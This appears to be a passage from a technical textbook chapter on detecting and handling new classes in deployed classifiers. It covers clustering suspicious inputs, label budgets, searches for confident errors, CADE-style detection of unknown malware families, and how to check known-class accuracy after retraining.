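An alarm shows that a batch has changed or that some inputs look unusual, but a team still has to find out what those inputs are. The team can group similar suspicious inputs and ask a person to label a few from each group.

### Grouping the suspicious inputs

The suspicious inputs may come from a distance score, a batch test's domain classifier, or the top of PULSE's ranking. Grouping them by the deployed classifier's features is risky, because feature collapse could put the rabbits from cluster R in the same group as the dogs. Engineers should therefore also group the inputs by features from another source, such as a network pretrained on varied images or the original measurements in a medical record.

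*McNdroid* (2026), a collection of Android malware from several years, gives a reason to use more than one kind of feature. For some families, the static features, which describe a program's code and declared settings, changed greatly over time. Features based on behaviour or on graphs changed less for some families and more for others. A group that is easy to see in one set of features may therefore be scattered in another.

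DBSCAN is a popular clustering method for this job because engineers don't have to choose the number of groups in advance. They set a radius and a minimum number of points. DBSCAN starts a cluster wherever that many points lie within the radius of one another, then extends it through neighbouring dense areas. It leaves isolated points unclustered. With a radius of 1 and a minimum of four points, forty rabbits around (3, 5) would form a cluster, and a single unusual dog would be left out.

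A reviewer can then compare examples from the middle and the edge of each group with the most similar training examples. The labelling form needs a "none of these" option, though even experts may not use it at first. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes an anecdote from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which physicians tried to work out which bacteria were causing an unusual number of pneumonia cases when the cause was a new virus.

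### How many labels it takes

If a share *q* of the inputs comes from the new class, the chance that *n* random labels include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the new class makes up 5% of inputs, a team needs to label 59 randomly chosen inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one example of it. If the class makes up 0.5%, the team needs to label 598. But in a group where 60% of the inputs are new, labeling four at random gives a 97% chance.

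A single new-class input could be a one-off, so a team will usually want several that resemble one another. If the team labels ten inputs from the group in which 60% are new-class, it will find six new-class inputs on average, and at least three 99% of the time. If it labelled random inputs instead, and 5% of them were new-class, it would need 120 labels to find six on average. If all ten inputs from a group turn out to belong to known classes, the group is probably not a new class, although up to about 26% of it could still be new.

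This saving depends on the new class being among the suspicious inputs. If its inputs are not suspicious under any score, the class will not appear in any group, so it is worth labeling some random inputs as well.

### Searching among confident predictions

Many labelling systems use uncertainty sampling, which selects the inputs with the lowest confidence for people to label. This helps improve a classifier near its decision boundaries. In the plane, however, it would select animals halfway between the cats and the dogs and almost never select a rabbit from P or R.

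Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, developed a search for confident errors. In their example, the training set contains black dogs and white and brown cats, so a classifier can learn to rely on colour alone. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. (Abrahao and colleagues retell the story with the colours reversed, so that a black dog becomes a "cat".) The search works as follows:

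1. Take the inputs to which the classifier gives one chosen label, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.65.
2. Divide them into groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description, such as the image regions its members share.
3. Ask a person to label one input from each group.
4. For each group *i*, compute the score below, label a random input from the group with the highest score, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

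$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group *i*, $N_i$ is the number of labels in that group, and *N* is the total number of labels. Each error found adds 1 to the reward, and each label subtracts a small amount. The square root favours groups with few labels. Suppose that, after 20 labels, one group has produced five errors in ten labels and another has produced none in two. Ignoring the subtraction for each label, their scores are 1.27 and 1.73, so the next label goes to the second group. The method also gives less weight to older results from a group as people work through it, because the group may run out of errors.

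The researchers tested the search on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and cats of other colours in the training half. They also used film reviews with some kinds of sentence missing from training, and a classifier trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same sizes. On the photographs, the search used few labels on white cats, which were in the training data, and many on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were not. It also found confident errors in the photographs more efficiently than random sampling, uncertainty sampling or two methods that chose the inputs farthest from the training data.

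In these experiments, people labelled 20% of the confident predictions, which would be 1,000 labels for every 5,000 such predictions. A white dog is not a new class, since "dog" was on the classifier's list, but the search should also work for new classes because it rewards any wrong label. This requires that the errors lie close together and that the available features distinguish them.

Abrahao and colleagues tried to avoid using human labels. They take a random sample of deployment inputs, put all of it in an extra class, and add it to the training set. They then split the combined data into parts, train the classifier on all but one part, and apply it to the remaining part, repeating this for each part. The classifier should assign most of the sample's inputs from known classes to those classes, because the training set has many clean examples of them. The researchers treat the inputs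 that the classifier still assigns to the extra class as examples of the new class, and retrain with them.

When house numbers were the new class for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the retrained network detected 99.7% of them, compared with 95.8% for Mahalanobis distance. In the harder of two tests on handwritten letters, with some letters missing from training, the average F-measure over the known and new classes rose from 54.2% to 91.3%. The photograph tests used new classes from other collections, so differences in image style may have helped detection. Someone still has to look at the examples to determine whether the extra class contains rabbits or blurry dogs, so the method is better suited to proposing a group for review than to confirming one.

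A simpler rule flags inputs that have both low entropy and a large distance from the training data. *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 759 photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The network correctly classified about 12% of these photographs, compared with 52% of ordinary ones. At best, the rule flagged 122 of the 759, while two standard outlier detectors, local outlier factor and isolation forest, flagged 33 and 23 in the same setting.

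This is weak evidence for the rule. The researchers do not report how many ordinary images the rule flagged, and a rule that flagged everything would have found all 759. The loosest threshold they tried necessarily gave the highest count. The photographs also belong to the 15 classes the network had learned, so the test covers unfamiliar-looking images of known classes rather than a new class.

### New malware families and CADE

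Security companies sort malicious programs into families, and new families appear all the time. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that finds programs from unknown families and explains what is unusual about them.

CADE trains an autoencoder to compress each program's features into a short list of numbers. Besides the reconstruction error, its loss has a contrastive term, which compares pairs of programs:

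$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two programs' compressed features, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 otherwise. With *m* = 5, two programs at a distance of 2 add 4 to the contrastive term if they are from the same family and 9 if they are not. Training therefore pulls programs from the same family together and pushes programs from different families at least *m* apart.

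The distance rule allows for families that are more spread out than others. For each family *i*, CADE finds the median distance $\tilde d_i$ of the training programs from the family's centre. It then computes $\text{MAD}_i$, which is a constant times the median deviation from $\tilde d_i$. A new program at a distance $d_i$ from the centre gets the score

$$A = \min_i \frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

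and CADE flags it if *A* exceeds 3.5. If the nearest family has a median distance of 1 and a MAD of 0.2, a program at a distance of 2 scores 5 and gets flagged. If the MAD is 0.5, it scores 2 and passes.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android programs from eight families in the Drebin collection. They left each family out of training in turn, training on older programs and testing on newer ones. They did the same with three kinds of network attack in the IDS2018 collection. The F1 score below combines precision (the share of inspected inputs that belong to the unknown class) and recall (the share of the unknown class that was found).

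| Method | Drebin, precision | Drebin, recall | Drebin, F1 | IDS2018, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Transcend (fit to each known family) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder without the contrastive term | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

These scores are optimistic for all three methods because the researchers ranked the programs and reported the F1 at the best cutoff in the ranking, which an analyst would not know in practice.

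CADE did worst when FakeInstaller was the unknown family. Many of its false alarms were programs from two known families, GingerMaster and Plankton, which had few early examples in the training set and had since changed. The same problem appeared in a test on 20,613 Windows programs from the security company Blue Hexagon. With five known families, CADE scored an F1 of 0.97 and caught programs from 161 of 165 new families. With 15 known families, the F1 dropped to 0.87, mainly because more programs from known families had changed.

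CADE explains a flag by looking for a small set of features that, if changed to the nearest family's usual values, would bring the program close to that family's centre. For one program from the unknown family FakeDoc, it picked 42 of more than a thousand features. Many concerned sending and reading text messages, which fits reports that FakeDoc signs its victims up for paid text services. An analyst can use such a list to judge whether a program does something new.

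Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2025) later found much lower scores in *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder*, which compares CADE with their own method on the same eight Drebin families. Their method trains on three programs at a time, two from one family and one from another, and uses DBSCAN to divide each family into clusters. It classes a program as unknown if the program lies farther from the nearest cluster's centre than any training program in that cluster. The first column of scores gives the F1 of a detector that flags every program, calculated from the size of each test set.

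| Unknown family | Flag everything | CADE | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| BaseBridge | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Kmin | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| FakeDoc | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Average of all eight | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

In this test CADE was only slightly better than flagging everything. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.96 from 2021, because this test used CADE's standard threshold instead of the best point on a ranked list. The researchers were also promoting a rival method. Even so, the difference suggests CADE may rank programs well but have a poor standard threshold.

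The triplet method also fails in some cases. On Windows programs, its F1 was 0.99 for one unknown family but 0.51 for another, sfone. Flagging everything would have given 0.74 for sfone. The researchers left out small families and programs compressed to hide their code, so results in practice could be worse. *SEED* (2026) reports that its own method detected malware from unseen periods or groups better than CADE on two of three collections.

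Holding out a family by its label can make a test misleading, because a supposedly unknown program may still have a near copy in the training set. *LFreeDA* (2025) cites evidence that programs from different families in a popular Microsoft collection are often very similar, so it leaves out a whole cluster of similar programs instead of a family.

### Telling the causes apart

The false alarms for GingerMaster and Plankton show that a distance score alone cannot distinguish a new class from a known class that has changed. The table lists signs that can help tell them apart.

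| Cause | Signs in the batch | What people find when they label examples | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | A compact group appears, while the other inputs look as before | The same kind of thing recurs, and no known label fits | Abstain or send to a person, then add a class and retrain |
| Changed appearance of a known class | One class moves or spreads, often gradually | A known label is right, but the examples look unlike the training set | Send to a person, then retrain with new examples |
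| Changed proportions | Each class looks as before, but the counts differ | Known labels are right and the examples look ordinary | Reweight the probabilities |
| Sensor fault | Many classes move in the same way, often on one device or from one date | Known labels are right or the input is unreadable, and the same defect recurs | Repair the sensor, and abstain until then |

One useful check is to set the suspicious group aside and repeat the batch test on the rest. If 100 rabbits from R have joined 1,900 cats and dogs, the remaining animals should match the reference batch. If a worn lens has instead raised every animal's measurement by three units, the remaining animals still won't match, because the measurements of all the cats and dogs have changed.

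No sign of a new class is conclusive without labels. A fogged camera pointed at a kennel could produce a compact group of unusual dog images, which would resemble a new class until someone looked at them. Engineers should also compare the group's devices, dates and software versions with those of other inputs. If a sensor fault coincides with another change, it helps to repair the sensor first, because the fault distorts every other comparison.

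### Choosing a response

The quickest response to a confirmed new class is to stop labelling inputs that resemble it. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest withholding a classifier's labels in groups where people have found errors. In the plane, a rule that withholds the label from any animal within three units of (2, 6) would catch 99% of the rabbits in R and fewer than one dog in 700. Engineers can write such a rule as soon as they know where the cluster is, without retraining the classifier. The unlabelled inputs can go to a person if there are enough reviewers.

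When only the proportions of the known classes change, engineers only need to correct the probabilities, with the same reweighting that PULSE uses for those classes. If dogs rise from 50% to 80% of the animals, the probability that an animal halfway between the clouds is a dog also rises from 50% to 80%. This correction does not account for rabbits, which engineers should set aside before they estimate the new proportions.

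Retraining can work with few labels if engineers choose the examples well. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a classifier that separated malicious from harmless Android programs had an F1 of only 0.70 on a newer collection. Retraining with 150 labelled programs selected by CADE raised the F1 to 0.92, compared with 0.76 for 150 selected by Transcend. The test covered changes in the appearance of two known classes, so it is not evidence about adding a new one.

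*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) adds new malware families to a classifier in two stages. It stores flagged programs and clusters them with DBSCAN each time another arrives. Once a stable cluster forms, a few labelled examples are enough to give the new family a reference point in feature space, and the classifier can begin to recognise it. After more examples accumulate, *FARM* retrains the whole network. On unseen families, the average F1 was 0.85 after the first stage and 0.94 after retraining.

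### Checking the known classes afterwards

Once a class is added, the classifier can mistake members of the old classes for the new one. Suppose the rabbits lie close to the dogs, around (2, 2), and engineers retrain with equal numbers of cats, dogs and rabbits. The best classifier then labels every animal near the dogs as a rabbit if its second measurement is above 1, and accuracy on dogs falls from 98% to 82%. If rabbits are actually a tenth as common as dogs, the boundary should be at 2.15, and only about 1.6% of dogs would lie above it. Engineers who collect many examples of a rare new class should therefore correct for its true share of the inputs.

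Adding a new class to a classifier can raise or lower its accuracy on the known classes. When Abrahao and colleagues added house numbers as a new class to a CIFAR-10 network, this accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.5%. When they added CIFAR-10 photographs as a new class to a house-number network, it fell from 95.8% to 94.5%.

To check for damage, engineers can run the old and new classifiers on the same known-class inputs, none of them used for training, and compare the results class by class, since an overall average could hide the loss for dogs. They can also count the predictions that changed. Suppose 30 of 2,000 inputs went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, a net loss of 18. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, this difference would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 6.5, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. As in the tests before deployment,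 the inputs should include altered pictures, such as foxes at night.

If accuracy on the known classes has dropped, engineers can include more of the old data in retraining. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes MADAR, a method that retrains malware detectors on a mixture of typical and unusual old programs. The unusual examples are needed because a classifier retrained only on typical dogs, for example, could start to label odd-looking dogs as rabbits.

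Retraining also changes the features, so engineers need to reset the detector's threshold and recompute the reference scores for batch tests. They should then keep labelling a small random sample of the deployed classifier's inputs. If the classifier makes no errors on 299 randomly sampled inputs, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that checks based on measured performance are more reliable than checks on the inputs alone, but that the information required for them is generally lacking for malware.

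One successful update does not keep a classifier accurate for long. In *McNdroid*, a larger monthly labelling budget improved some results on malware from the same period as the training data or soon after, but performance still declined on malware from much later.
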